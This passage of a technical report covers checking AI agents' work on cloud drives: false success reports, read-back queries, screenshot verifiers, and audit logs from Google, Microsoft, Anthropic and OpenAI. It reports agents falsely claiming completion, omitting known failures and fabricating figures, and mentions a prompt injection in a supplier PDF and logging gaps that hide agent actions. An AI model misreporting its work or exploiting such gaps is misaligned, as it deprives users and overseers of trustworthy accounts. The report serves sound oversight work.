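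Advani found another sign of this in the written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success in tau2-bench. Its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. But inferring success from an action doesn't explain many of the AppWorld failures. The strongest signs of false success there were repeated requests to read data, followed by a claim of completion, with no request that would have changed anything.

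Training may also reward agents for appearing to finish. If a grader can't tell a finished job from a convincing report of one, the model gets the same reward for both, and the report takes less work. Admitting a gap could even lower the score. Advani's judges show that at least some models that might do the grading can mistake a convincing report for finished work. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful.

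Smyth and colleagues also suggest a version of this explanation in which the graders make no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, training would not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only after training, on longer and duller jobs.

None of these studies tested either version by changing the training and measuring the result. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's remedy for o3, which was to train it on impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. The remedy may have been too narrow, since a review that is possible but tedious differs from an impossible task, or training rewards may be only part of the cause.

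When an agent leaves known obstacles out of its report, the omission is harder to explain as an honest mistake than other reporting failures, because the model has already encountered the problem. A clear message after each file move would help an agent that assumes its clicks have worked, but would do little for one that sees two of five uploads fail and doesn't report the failures.

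## Checking whether the drive changed as intended

After an agent drags 34 invoices to the archive, the web page usually shows a short notice that the files have moved. This notice sometimes appears before the drive's servers have made the change. To confirm the move, someone has to query the servers about each file and compare the results with a record of the drive from before the agent started.

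### Messages that come too early

OneDrive can show a move before it reaches the cloud. If a work or school computer runs the OneDrive sync app, a small web server on that computer can handle the moves, renames and copies that a user makes in the browser. Microsoft's *Work with OneDrive web app when offline* explains that the changes then sync to the cloud, right away or when the internet connection returns. An agent could move 34 invoices, see them in the new folder and finish its job while the cloud still has them in the old one. Reloading the page may not reveal the mismatch, because the page can draw on the same local copy.

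A colleague might also have moved one of the invoices elsewhere in the meantime. If OneDrive can't resolve the conflict, it shows a pop-up notice, which may appear after the agent has stopped checking the screen. This offline mode is on by default, but it excludes personal accounts and any drive with more than 250,000 files, and it doesn't let users delete or share files without a connection.

Programs can also get a reply before the work is finished. When an app asks Microsoft's programming interface to copy a large folder, the server may reply "202 Accepted", which means only that it has accepted the request. Microsoft supplies a web address for tracking progress, which the app has to check to find out whether the copy finished without error. An agent that took the first reply as success might delete the original folder before the copy was complete.

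Lists and search results can also lag behind. Google doesn't say how long the delay after a bulk deletion can last. According to Box's *Search indexing*, new or changed files usually appear in search results within 10 minutes but can take longer. rclone's documentation describes recent uploads missing from file lists for Google's shared drives when the tool uses its fast listing option, and suggests waiting about an hour. An agent that can't find a file it has just uploaded should therefore wait before uploading it again, or the user may end up with two copies.

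### Tests with false confirmations

Delays usually resolve on their own, but a confirmation can also be false. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with false confirmations and other problems. They built working copies of seven kinds of website, including Gmail, Amazon and the share-trading site Robinhood, but no cloud drive.

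Each agent attempted 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers had altered something. For example, they slowed down a reply, added a look-alike product, or showed a "Saved" message for a change that the server had not saved. They designed every alteration so that a competent user could notice it and work around it.

A program used the site's database to score each run, much as ClawsBench does. In one task, the agent had to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marked only four got part of the score but failed the task. An agent that marked all five plus an unrelated message also failed.

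In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on the copy of Amazon. It submitted the return, received a forged reply indicating success, and declared the job finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It had completed the same task on the normal site.

The same model also had to sell one stock and buy another with the proceeds. Gemini reported that it had sold all 92 shares, but no sale had gone through, and the page showed its orders as pending.

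The six agents that read a text version of each page failed 70% of the runs in which the site falsely confirmed a change. In one part of the data, look-alike entries alone lowered the pass rate by 4.8 percentage points, while silently ignored changes alone lowered it by 51.5 points. This was not a randomised comparison, but the difference suggests that agents are much worse at checking a result than at telling similar items apart.

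Between 54 and 85% of the altered runs that these six agents declared finished had failed, depending on the model. For three agents that worked only from screenshots, the range was 65 to 94%. The agents' instructions required them to verify that the task was complete before reporting, so that rule alone wasn't enough to prevent false reports of completion.

Unlike Advani's, these percentages aren't rates of false claims, because an agent could declare a run finished without claiming success. They also come from sites that the researchers had altered to cause trouble, and the models are no longer the newest. Even on the normal sites, the screenshot agents passed only 10 to 34% of tasks. Most of their failures on the altered sites came from problems such as repeating an action without making progress.

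People coped better than the six text-reading agents, which lost an average of 22.9 points on the full set of tasks. On a sample of 140 tasks, people's first-attempt pass rate fell from 76.4% on the normal sites to 66.4% on the altered ones. Yin and colleagues recommend that such agents reread the relevant data before declaring a task finished.

### Reading back the result

Read-back is a fresh query of the drive state after an action, to confirm that the drive made the intended change. For the invoice job, it could work like this:

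1. Before the agent starts, a program records each file's ID, parent folder, checksum and permissions, and whether it is in the trash.
2. The program writes down the expected state of each file after the job.
3. The agent acts, preferably on one file first.
4. The program queries the file again by its ID, through a different channel from the one the agent used.
5. It compares the result with the expected state.
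6. If anything differs, it waits briefly and queries again. If the difference remains, it stops the agent and alerts the user.

An ordinary program should make the comparison and send the result directly to the user. If the agent's model did this, it could leave a failed check out of its report, as agents have left out other obstacles they met.

If the agent clicked in the web page, the program can check the result through a connector, ideally a read-only one. A synced folder on the same laptop is a poor substitute, because it may show changes that haven't reached the cloud.

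Querying by file ID also avoids some errors that file lists can cause. Google's programming interface includes trashed files in its lists by default, so a program that counts files without checking the trashed field could count the 6 duplicates as still in use. But once the owner trashes a file, Google leaves it out of everyone else's lists, although anyone with access can still look up its details. If an invoice disappeared from the accountant's list, a program using that account couldn't determine from the list alone whether the user had trashed the invoice or moved it to a private folder.

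Checking the first invoice before moving the other 33 takes little time and limits the damage if the agent has picked the wrong archive. It conflicts with some advice on making agents faster. DeMartino and Schmidt, in *Building Computer Use Agents*, suggest having the model group 5 to 20 actions together when the state of the page allows it. Their main example is filling in a form, where the user can correct a wrong entry before submitting it, but a user has no chance to correct a batch of 20 deletions before they take effect.

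### Checking the invoices

The table shows what the program should find when the agent has finished.

| | 34 invoices to keep | 6 duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In the private archive, matched by folder ID | In the trash |
| Content | Same checksum as before | Same checksum as an invoice in the archive |
| Permissions | Only the user has access | Nobody new has access |

The location check compares folder IDs, so it catches an invoice moved to "Archive 2026", the folder shared with the sales team, instead of to the private archive. It also catches an invoice that never left the shared folder.

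The content check would have caught the loss of invoice 1017. If the duplicates are exact copies of six different invoices, the original 40 files have 34 different checksums, and the 34 files in the archive should have the same 34. In the bad run, the agent trashed both copies of invoice 1017 and kept both copies of another invoice. The archive therefore has 34 files but only 33 different checksums, and the missing checksum identifies the lost invoice.

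Yin and colleagues avoid the same mistake by scoring with a program that pairs each required change with one actual change. Simply counting changes would accept duplicates and changes to the wrong entries.

Google provides no checksums for files in its own Docs format, so a program would have to export the text before and after the job and compare the two versions. Checksums also can't show that two scans are of the same paper invoice, so a person or a model has to compare them.

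To check permissions, the program can request the IDs of the users who have access to each file. These would reveal that a former bookkeeper still has direct access to one invoice, which the archive folder's settings wouldn't show.

After the agent moves a folder, the program has to check the files at every level, because Google updates inherited permissions in all the subfolders too.

Permissions need checking even if nobody moves anything. Google warns that it doesn't support simultaneous changes to one file's permissions and only the last change takes effect. If the agent removes the accountant's access to an invoice just as the user shares the invoice with a colleague, the accountant might keep access.

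Read-back won't catch a mistake in the expected state. If the agent wrongly decides that two different bills are duplicates and the program derives the expected state from that decision, the check will still pass. A fixed rule can prevent this error by letting the agent trash a file only if another file with the same checksum will remain.

### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can do everything the user asked and still damage something else. Yin and colleagues classified failed runs by text-reading agents. In 18% of these, the agent met every requirement but broke a rule about what should stay the same, usually by changing other data. The share was about 40% on the copy of Robinhood.

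Checking the 40 invoices wouldn't reveal that the agent had also renamed a tax return in another folder. To find such changes with Google's tools, the program requests a token before the agent starts. The token is a code that marks the current point in the account's list of changes. After the agent finishes, the program can use the token to request the changes made since then. The list covers both the user's own files and files others have shared with the user, and gives the current state of each changed file.

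If a file on that list isn't one of the 40 invoices, someone should look into it. This doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake, because a colleague may have edited the file while the agent was working. The list gives only the file's current state, so the program needs an earlier record to show what changed. If the program recorded only the invoice folder beforehand, the user would learn that the tax return had changed but might not learn its old name.

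### Judging a run from its screenshots

A program can't always query the application's data, because some applications have no suitable programming interface and some users won't grant access. The alternative is a verifier, a program or model that uses the recorded sequence of screenshots and actions in a run (the trajectory) to judge whether the agent did what the user asked. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Microsoft Research, describes one such system, the Universal Verifier.

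The Universal Verifier begins with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. A model writes the rubric from the user's request alone, before the system looks at the run. In early versions, a single model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the criteria tended to match what the agent had done. For the invoice job, the rubric might award points for identifying the 6 duplicates, trashing them, and moving the other 34 invoices to the private archive.

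The criteria must come from the request. One earlier rubric took points off for a missing ticket price when the user had asked only for a concert and some songs by the performers. Some criteria are conditional, such as naming any invoice that the agent couldn't move. If every move succeeds, the verifier leaves that criterion out of the score.

Next, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. The verifier selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and extracts the evidence from them. If two are equally relevant, it uses the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. This selection helps with long jobs. An older verifier, WebVoyager, uses only the last 30 screenshots by default, so it could miss an invoice that the agent trashed near the start.

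The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. When the agent's account conflicts with the screenshots, the verifier relies on the screenshots. In one run, the agent reported that an AI model had improved a test score by 6.2%, but the figure in the research abstract it had opened was 2.8%.

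There are two final scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the job:

process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

The outcome is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It can differ from the process score when something blocks the agent. For example, if the accountant owns one of the duplicates, the agent can't trash it in Google Drive. An agent that reports this clearly could get full marks for process but still fail on outcome.

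The verifier also searches the run for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate. In one example, a user wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part, and the agent added the part to the shopping cart. An unrequested change almost always means a failed outcome, but it takes only some points off the process score. For the invoice job, this search could reveal that the agent had shared a folder with someone the user hadn't mentioned, if the screenshots or actions showed it.

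Finally, the verifier classifies any errors and identifies the steps where they happened. The whole procedure takes a fair amount of computation. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

### How well the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two existing verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge. WebVoyager uses screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the full list of the agent's actions. WebJudge uses the actions and selected screenshots, but not the final answer.

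The table compares the verifiers' outcome judgements with human labels on two sets of runs. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. "False pass" is the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that the verifier accepted. "False fail" is the share of successful runs that it rejected.

| Verifier and model | Kappa, set 1 | False pass, set 1 | False fail, set 1 | Kappa, set 2 | False pass, set 2 | False fail, set 2 |
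|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older verifiers a newer model made them accept fewer failed runs but reject more successful ones. The Universal Verifier did better with the same model, so its design accounts for at least part of the improvement. It still rejected nearly a third of the successful runs. This trade-off is tolerable on a cloud drive, because the user can check a false alarm in a few minutes but could lose an invoice if the verifier accepts a failed run.

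The results probably make the verifier look better than it is. Its designer refined it using the 140 runs in the first set, so the 1% may not hold for new runs. The second set, with 106 runs, is a fairer test, but the human judges saw the verifier's verdicts before giving the labels used in the table.

When the same people judged the runs before seeing the verifier's verdict, kappa between them and the verifier was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. Their agreement with one another was higher, at 0.57. So for this set, the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other depends on the labels people gave after seeing the verdict.

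Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure. The judges may have deferred to the verifier, but some had missed real errors. One judge, for example, had at first credited an agent that found a list of maps but never gave it to the user.

Experts make such mistakes too. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that expert judges had marked as successful in another collection, AgentRewardBench, and considered 8 of them failures.

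The choice of verifier can change an agent's apparent success rate considerably. WebVoyager's own verifier passed 90.6% of GPT-5's runs on its benchmark, whereas the Universal Verifier passed 71.0%. This comparison had no human labels, so it doesn't show which figure is more accurate.

All the human-labeled runs in the two main sets came from Fara-7B, a small model working on web tasks. A stronger agent may make subtler mistakes, and the study did not test the verifier on the contents of a cloud drive.

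### Queries and screenshots compared

If the program can query the drive, it can get each invoice's exact folder, checksum and permissions without needing a model to interpret a screenshot. But it needs access to the account and a correct list of the intended changes. The user may be reluctant to give a connector access to the whole drive just to check a clean-up of 40 files.

A screenshot verifier works with any application that has a screen. It can check things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether the agent had a good reason to treat two scans as duplicates, but it can't check anything that never appeared on screen, such as sharing settings the agent didn't open.

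A false "moved" notice can also mislead a verifier that treats screenshots as the truth. Rosset and colleagues report no test with forged confirmations like those of Yin and colleagues. The Universal Verifier should still be less vulnerable than Advani's judges to a confident closing message, because it checks the agent's claims against the screenshots.

DeMartino and Schmidt, who work for Google Cloud, use both kinds of evidence in their tool for testing agents. One part makes exact checks, such as whether a database contains the right values, and they use its result to decide whether the agent succeeded. Two other parts use Gemini to review the agent's actions and a video of the session. These reviews can reveal that the agent reached the right result by accident.

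Checks on a cloud drive should likewise rely on the query to determine where an invoice is and who can open it. Screenshots are still useful for detecting actions that don't change the files. If the agent opens the user's tax return while looking for duplicates, the file's location, content and permissions stay the same, so the query would show nothing wrong, but a screenshot would show the open document.

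## What the logs record and whom they name

The drive provider's log can show that an account opened, moved, deleted or shared a file. If the agent works in a browser where the user has signed in, that account is the user's. The agent log is needed to establish that an agent took the action and on what instruction. Administrators can export much of that log from some products and none of it from others.

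### What Google and Microsoft log

Google's *Drive log events* describes a log that an organisation's administrator can search. An entry can include the time, the type of event, the file's title and ID, its owner, and the email address of the account that acted. If someone changes a file's sharing, the entry can also show the old and new settings and the person whose access changed. Google also logs searches, so if an agent types "tax return" into Drive's search box, the query goes into the log.

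According to Google's *Data retention and lag times*, Drive events usually appear in the logs within a couple of minutes, though in rare cases an event never appears. Events stay available for six months. Administrators can't delete them or change that period, but they can share the logs with Google Cloud and set a longer period there.

Google logs most events only for files whose owners have a supported edition of Google Workspace, its service for organisations. Free personal accounts have no administrator's log. Some editions, such as Enterprise Standard, add a more powerful investigation tool, which raises the export limit from 100,000 rows to 30 million.

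An event also goes into the log of the organization that owns the file. Suppose the accountant works for another firm and owns one of the 40 invoices. If the agent edits that invoice, the entry goes into that firm's log, and the user's own administrator won't find it.

Event names can be misleading. Google logs a download when someone previews a PDF in Drive, so an agent that opens all 40 invoices to compare them could leave 40 download events. Apps4.Pro's *How to Audit SharePoint*, a software vendor's guide to Microsoft's logs, suggests treating more than 200 downloads by one user in 24 hours as a sign of insider risk. A similar rule for Google Drive would flag an agent that opened 400 PDFs in a day to compare them as a possible case of employee theft.

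Google does not log a download when someone attaches a Drive file to an email in Gmail. If malicious instructions in a supplier's PDF caused the agent to email the other 39 invoices as attachments, the Drive log would have no download events for them. The administrator would have to check the separate Gmail log.

The Microsoft 365 audit log covers OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file store for teams. It has different event names for opening, previewing, downloading, moving and deleting a file, and for creating or using a link that works without signing in. For a move, it records the destination folder and file name, which would show whether the invoices went to "Archive" or "Archive 2026". According to Syskit, another vendor, the entry for an opened file includes the user's sign-in name, IP address and the exact time.

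Deletions are easy to miss in Microsoft's log. CIAOPS's *Step-by-step*, a guide for administrators, lists separate events for deleting a file, recycling it and removing it from the recycle bin. Microsoft has also renamed its file-deleted event, according to *An Explosion of Audit Events for Legacy SharePoint Online Authentication* from Office 365 for IT Pros, so an old saved search may miss some deletions. *Step-by-step* adds that many customers can search back 180 days, while those with the more expensive E5 licence can search back a year for some data.

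A log entry for an opened file doesn't prove that anyone opened it. Goodwin (2024), in *What level of M365/EntraID/Azure auditing is needed to unequivocally determine user activity*, describes finding many such entries for an employee who should not have had access to the files. The employee had never opened the files; the browser had fetched them in advance while loading pages. Google's apps also fetch nearby files during a preview, but Google logs these fetches under a separate event name, so investigators can exclude them.

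### The user's name on the agent's click

None of the log fields that Google lists shows whether an agent was clicking in the user's own browser, though Google warns that the list is not exhaustive. If an agent trashed an invoice this way, the log entry would name the user, even if the user was away from the computer.

The entry's other details may not help either. If ChatGPT works in the user's regular Chrome, its clicks come from the user's usual computer, so I expect the IP address and device in the log to look normal.

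Clicks in ChatGPT's remote cloud browser should come from an unfamiliar IP address, which helps identify them, but people who use a VPN also appear under unfamiliar addresses. If an employee denies having deleted a client's file, Google's log alone can't prove whether the employee or ChatGPT deleted it.

A connector leaves a clearer record, because Google's log has fields for the ID and name of the outside app that performed an action. If ChatGPT trashed an invoice through its Google Drive connector, the entry should name both the user and ChatGPT. When an app reads a file this way, Google logs "Item content accessed" instead of a view or a download, so an administrator who searches only for views and downloads would miss these reads.

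An organisation can also authorise an application to act for all its users without asking each of them. Google marks these events as impersonation and still records the user and the app. The records do not identify the model that chose the file or the instruction the model was following.

An agent that deletes files from a synced folder is harder to trace. The deletion reaches Google through Drive for desktop, so the log could at most identify the sync program, not the command that emptied the folder on the laptop.

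Shared connections can also hide who gave the agent a job. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* describe a feature from 29 September 2026 that lets a team owner enable a connection for the whole team, so colleagues don't each have to connect their own accounts. If five people give ChatGPT jobs through one connected Google account, the Drive log will presumably name that account every time, and only OpenAI's records could show which of the five asked for a deletion.

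### Giving the agent its own identity

Giving the agent its own Google account would largely solve the attribution problem, because the log would list the agent's actions under that account and everything else under the user's. A separate account also limits the files the agent can reach.

The agent's account should belong to the user's organisation, since Google often shows outside accounts as anonymous and doesn't log their IP addresses. Someone also has to record who gave the agent each job, because the Drive log would name only the agent.

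Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that a cloud session belongs to either a user or an agent. When Cowork runs a scheduled task in the cloud, the record includes the agent's ID and, if known, the person who started it. It omits the task's name and schedule, so an investigator would have to identify a weekly folder clean-up from the session's contents.

The agent's ID exists only in Anthropic's records. If the scheduled task reaches Google Drive through an employee's account, Google's log will still show the employee's name.

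Google has a similar log for its own Workspace Studio, where organisations set up automated workflows. The log records user and agent activity there, which could help explain what a workflow did, but it doesn't cover another company's agent clicking in Drive.

### Anthropic's records

Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and Compliance API (the interface organisations use to retrieve records) did not originally cover Cowork, the agent that deleted Davidov's family photos. MintMCP, which sells logging tools for AI agents, cites Anthropic's warning against using Cowork for regulated work. Anthropic later announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that customers on the Enterprise plan could retrieve Cowork sessions through the API. The API now also covers the built-in chat of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

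For each session, an administrator can retrieve a transcript with the user's prompts, Claude's replies, its tool calls and the text of their results. It also shows which model wrote each reply. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines for six years unless the organisation has set a different period. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period.

Anthropic replaces each screenshot in the transcripts with the words "image content not shown" and omits the model's hidden reasoning. An investigator could read where on the screen Claude clicked but could not see which file was there.

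The transcript also leaves out any reply that the user stops before Claude finishes it, so a user who sees something going wrong and presses stop may lose the explanation for it. Several messages can share one timestamp because Anthropic records the time of each call to the model, not the time of each step.

Anthropic cautions that transcripts of sessions on a user's machine do not show what happened on the device. If Claude ran a script that emptied a folder, the transcript would contain the command and its output, but it would list the deleted files only if the script printed their names.

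Approvals are in a separate event stream, which an organisation on the Team or Enterprise plan can send to its own logging system. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that for each tool action, the stream records whether the user approved or rejected it, or Claude started it automatically under existing permissions.

By default, however, the stream leaves out prompts, replies and the details of tool calls. If Davidov's wife's computer had been part of such a workplace, the log could have shown that the user approved an action and that a command ran successfully, but not the path in the command that deleted the photos. An administrator can turn on those details for sessions started from the desktop app, but not for sessions started on the web or a phone.

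As of late 2026, Anthropic's session transcripts exclude:

- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, use a developer's API key, or go through another company's cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock.
- Sessions under an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data.
- Claude in Chrome sessions on a user's machine in organisations that have switched on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

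An organisation also has to enable the interface before it needs a transcript. Only the account's Primary Owner can do this, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, and transcripts don't include sessions that ended before Anthropic began capturing them. If a company enables the interface the day after an agent deletes its invoices, it will have no transcript of the deletion. It could still export an older type of audit log, which goes back 180 days but contains no conversation content.

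### OpenAI's records

OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says the logs are available to Enterprise and Edu customers, who must download them continuously to keep them longer. If ChatGPT trashed both copies of invoice 1017 on 1 December, the log entries would expire around when Google permanently deleted the files. By February, when the accountant asked for the invoice, OpenAI's log would no longer show why it was missing.

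A log may not include an agent's clicks. ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, recorded conversations in the compliance logs but not the agent's individual actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser.

Security vendors give different accounts of the newer logs. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work*, from July 2026, describes logs that contain prompts and responses but no files, actions or tool calls. Enkrypt AI, whose product reads the same logs, says they include queries to connected apps, the results of those queries, and tool calls made by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI may have added records between the two accounts, or the logs may cover different things for different products.

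Neither account gives a reason to expect a record of browser clicks, and OpenAI doesn't mention compliance logs on its help page for the cloud browser. An organisation can test whether clicks are recorded by asking ChatGPT to trash a dummy file through the browser and then looking for the click in the exported log. It should repeat the test from time to time, since OpenAI changes these products often.

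The clearest exclusion is Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. According to a July 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, Atlas sends nothing to the compliance logs, and the company's usual data retention and deletion rules may not cover the agent's activity. OpenAI told customers not to use Atlas with confidential data, which would rule out most company drives.

Codex has much better records, because organisations can export its prompts, approval decisions and tool results to their own logging systems. Its records in the compliance logs also last up to 30 days, and OpenAI's *Governance* notes that they exclude work done with an API key. A developer could therefore use Codex with a company API key to reorganise a synced folder and leave no record in those logs.

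### Google's and Microsoft's agents

Google has a separate log for Gemini in Workspace and keeps it for six months. The Drive log has an entry when Gemini reads a file other than the one the user has open, but none when it reads the open file. If a user opens one invoice and asks Gemini to compare it with the others in the folder, the Drive log should show that Gemini read the others, but not that it read the open one.

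A company that builds its own agent with Google's computer-use tool can keep the fullest record, because its client can save everything that passes through the loop, including the screenshots and the user's answer to each confirmation request. But the company has to write the code for that, and then store and protect the records.

Microsoft records the activities of Copilot, its AI assistant, in the same audit log as OneDrive and SharePoint events, according to its *Audit log activities*. An administrator can therefore search for both in one place. This wouldn't help with another company's agent that clicks in OneDrive's web page, because Microsoft has no record of the user's instructions to that agent.

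### Reconstructing one deletion

OpenAI points out that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, so the investigator has to work out why. Investigating one trashed invoice takes at least nine pieces of information. The table shows where to find them if Claude trashed the invoice in the user's signed-in browser and the organisation has an Enterprise plan with Anthropic and a supported edition of Google Workspace.

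| Information | Google's Drive log | Anthropic's records |
|---|---|---|
| User | Account's email address | User ID and email address |
| Agent and version | Missing | Product and model |
| Instruction | Missing | User's prompt |
| Approval | Missing | Cowork's event stream only |
| Screenshot before the click | Missing | Placeholder |
| Action | Type of event | Tool call |
| File identifier | File ID | Only if it appeared in the session's text |
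| Result | Entry for the completed event | Tool result and final report |
| Time | Time of the event | Time of the call to the model |

Suppose that in February the accountant asks for invoice 1017, and the administrator searches the Drive log for its title. The log shows that the user's account removed two files with that name on 1 December, each with its own ID. The user remembers asking Claude to tidy the folder that day, so the administrator retrieves the transcript, which contains the instruction to delete 6 duplicates, a series of clicks, and a final report that the job succeeded.

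The administrator now knows what happened to the invoice but not why Claude trashed both copies. Claude may have treated each file as a spare copy of the other. Or it may have correctly trashed one copy and then clicked the other by mistake because the list had moved up a row. The two mistakes need different remedies, and a screenshot from before each click would probably show which one Claude made.

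The file IDs would help more if they were also in the agent log. A developer could have the client look up the ID of the selected file before each deletion and save it with the screenshot. The administrator could then match the click to the Drive entry by ID instead of by time.

The product and model names may not be enough to identify which version of the agent was running. An update to the browser extension could change how Claude clicks without changing the model, and Anthropic's session records have no field for the extension's version. An organisation that manages its employees' browsers could keep its own record of the installed version.

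### The cost of keeping screenshots

A full recording of the invoice job would contain a picture of every invoice the agent opened, including the suppliers' prices and bank details. Those pictures are a second copy of the files, outside the drive and its permissions. If the user removes the accountant's access to an invoice or deletes the invoice, the pictures stay in the recording.

Screenshots also capture information unrelated to the task. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that whatever is visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. In a cloud drive, this could include the names of a colleague's medical documents in a list of recent files. Anthropic also saves sessions from the extension's side panel to the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices.

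Anthropic may still hold screenshots that are left out of an export. When Claude works without asking for approval each time, an automatic safety check can use the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy with its record of the check. Anthropic doesn't offer its no-retention option for Claude in Chrome. The user's employer could therefore bear some of the privacy risk of stored screenshots without being able to use them in an investigation.

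Screenshots can outlast the files they show. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and then took up to 90 days to remove them. If a user had deleted a conversation on 31 December, the same day an invoice was deleted from Google's trash, a screenshot of the invoice could have stayed on OpenAI's systems until the end of March.

Text records carry some of the same risk. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords, web addresses or personal data in its transcripts, and advises customers to treat the transcripts as sensitive. If Claude reads a salary spreadsheet through a connector, the salaries can appear in the transcript, where an administrator without access to the payroll folder could read them.

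An organisation therefore needs to decide separately who can read agent logs and who can read the drive. Only a workspace owner can grant permission to read conversation messages through OpenAI's compliance service. Users can lock a ChatGPT conversation with a PIN, but it still appears in the compliance logs. An employee who locks a chat about a confidential file may not realise that the employer can still read the chat.

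Masking sensitive details reduces the damage if the wrong person gets into the logs. Software could black out account numbers before saving a screenshot, but it will miss some and may hide evidence. For example, two invoices that differ only in their bank details would look identical once masked. ChatGPT agent stopped taking screenshots while the user had control of the browser, a simpler precaution that kept typed passwords out of the record.

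A log can also record actions without screenshots. OpenAI's Computer History, an optional feature that records what a person does in chosen apps and websites, saves interaction events but no screenshots, according to Collab365's *OpenAI gives Enterprise admins control over ChatGPT screen context capture*. A similar log of an agent's work on a cloud drive would expose less. But unless it also saved the file ID, the administrator still couldn't answer the question about invoice 1017.

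A reasonable compromise is to keep only the screenshots taken just before and just after the agent deletes a file, moves it or changes its sharing settings. For the 6 duplicates, that would mean 12 screenshots, nearly all of them showing a list of files instead of an open invoice. The organisation could delete the screenshots after six months, when the matching entries in Google's log expire, unless the law requires it to keep them longer.

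Cropping each picture to the file list would remove more private material, but the crop has to include the folder's name and the column headings. Without them, an investigator could see which row the agent clicked but not which folder that row was in.

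## Comparing the records and protecting them from alteration

After a job on a cloud drive, the user may have the agent's report, the agent log and the provider log. Reconciliation means matching them item by item to find anything that appears in one but not another. The comparison is only as reliable as the logs, so the organisation also needs a way to detect whether someone has changed them after they were written.

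### Matching claims to events

A program can reconcile the records in five steps:

1. Turn the report into a list of claims. Each claim has an operation, a file ID and, where relevant, the destination folder or the person who gained access.
2. Put the times in both logs on the same clock.
3. For each claim, look for an action in the agent log and an event in the provider log with the same file ID and operation, close together in time (within two minutes, say).
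4. Cross off each event once it has supported a claim, so that it can't support another.
5. List the claims that have no event and the events that have no claim.

The first step is hard if the report gives only totals. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which compares agents' reports with their session logs, describes claims such as "modified 39 files" when the log showed only a handful of writes. It is better to have the agent list every file it moved or deleted.

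If the report is ordinary prose, a language model can compare it with the log, but it will make some mistakes. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a model listed the claims it judged the log to contradict and quoted each one from the report. A second pass discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the report. On 60 test cases, the method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87, so about one flag in eleven was wrong and it missed about one misleading report in eight.

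The same event can have different times in the two records because Google displays event times in the time zone of the administrator's browser, while the agent log may use another. A laptop's clock can also be wrong. A simple way to measure the difference is to have the agent rename a dummy file at the start of the job, then compare the two recorded times.

An agent that works by clicking may leave a log without file IDs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording that an action happened from recording enough to reconstruct it. Unless the software saved the file ID at the time, the program comparing the records has to match entries by time alone, which is unreliable when the agent clicks every few seconds.

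### The invoice job

Suppose the agent reports 6 deletions and 34 moves. The program leaves out views and downloads and finds 41 events in the provider log.

| | Agent's claims | Provider's events | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Moves | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Changes of sharing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 41 | 39 |

The match rates are

claims supported = 39 / 40 = 97.5%

events explained = 39 / 41 ≈ 95.1%

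Both figures look good, but one of the agent's claims and two events in the log have no match. The agent claimed to have moved invoice 1022 to the archive, but the log has no such move. It has a deletion with the same file ID, so the agent probably trashed an invoice that it meant to keep. The other unmatched event gave an outside email address access to the archive folder, which now holds 33 invoices.

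These two events are the only harmful ones in the job, but the job would still pass at a mark of 95%. In a job with 400 invoices and the same two events, 99.5% of events would be explained. A person should therefore check every leftover item, whatever the percentage, starting with deletions and sharing changes.

The program has to check each of the agent's claims against the recorded events, and each event against the claims. If it only checked the claims, it would detect the missing move but not the change of sharing, because the agent made no claim about it.

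The agent log can help explain what is left over:

| Agent's report | Agent log | Provider log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
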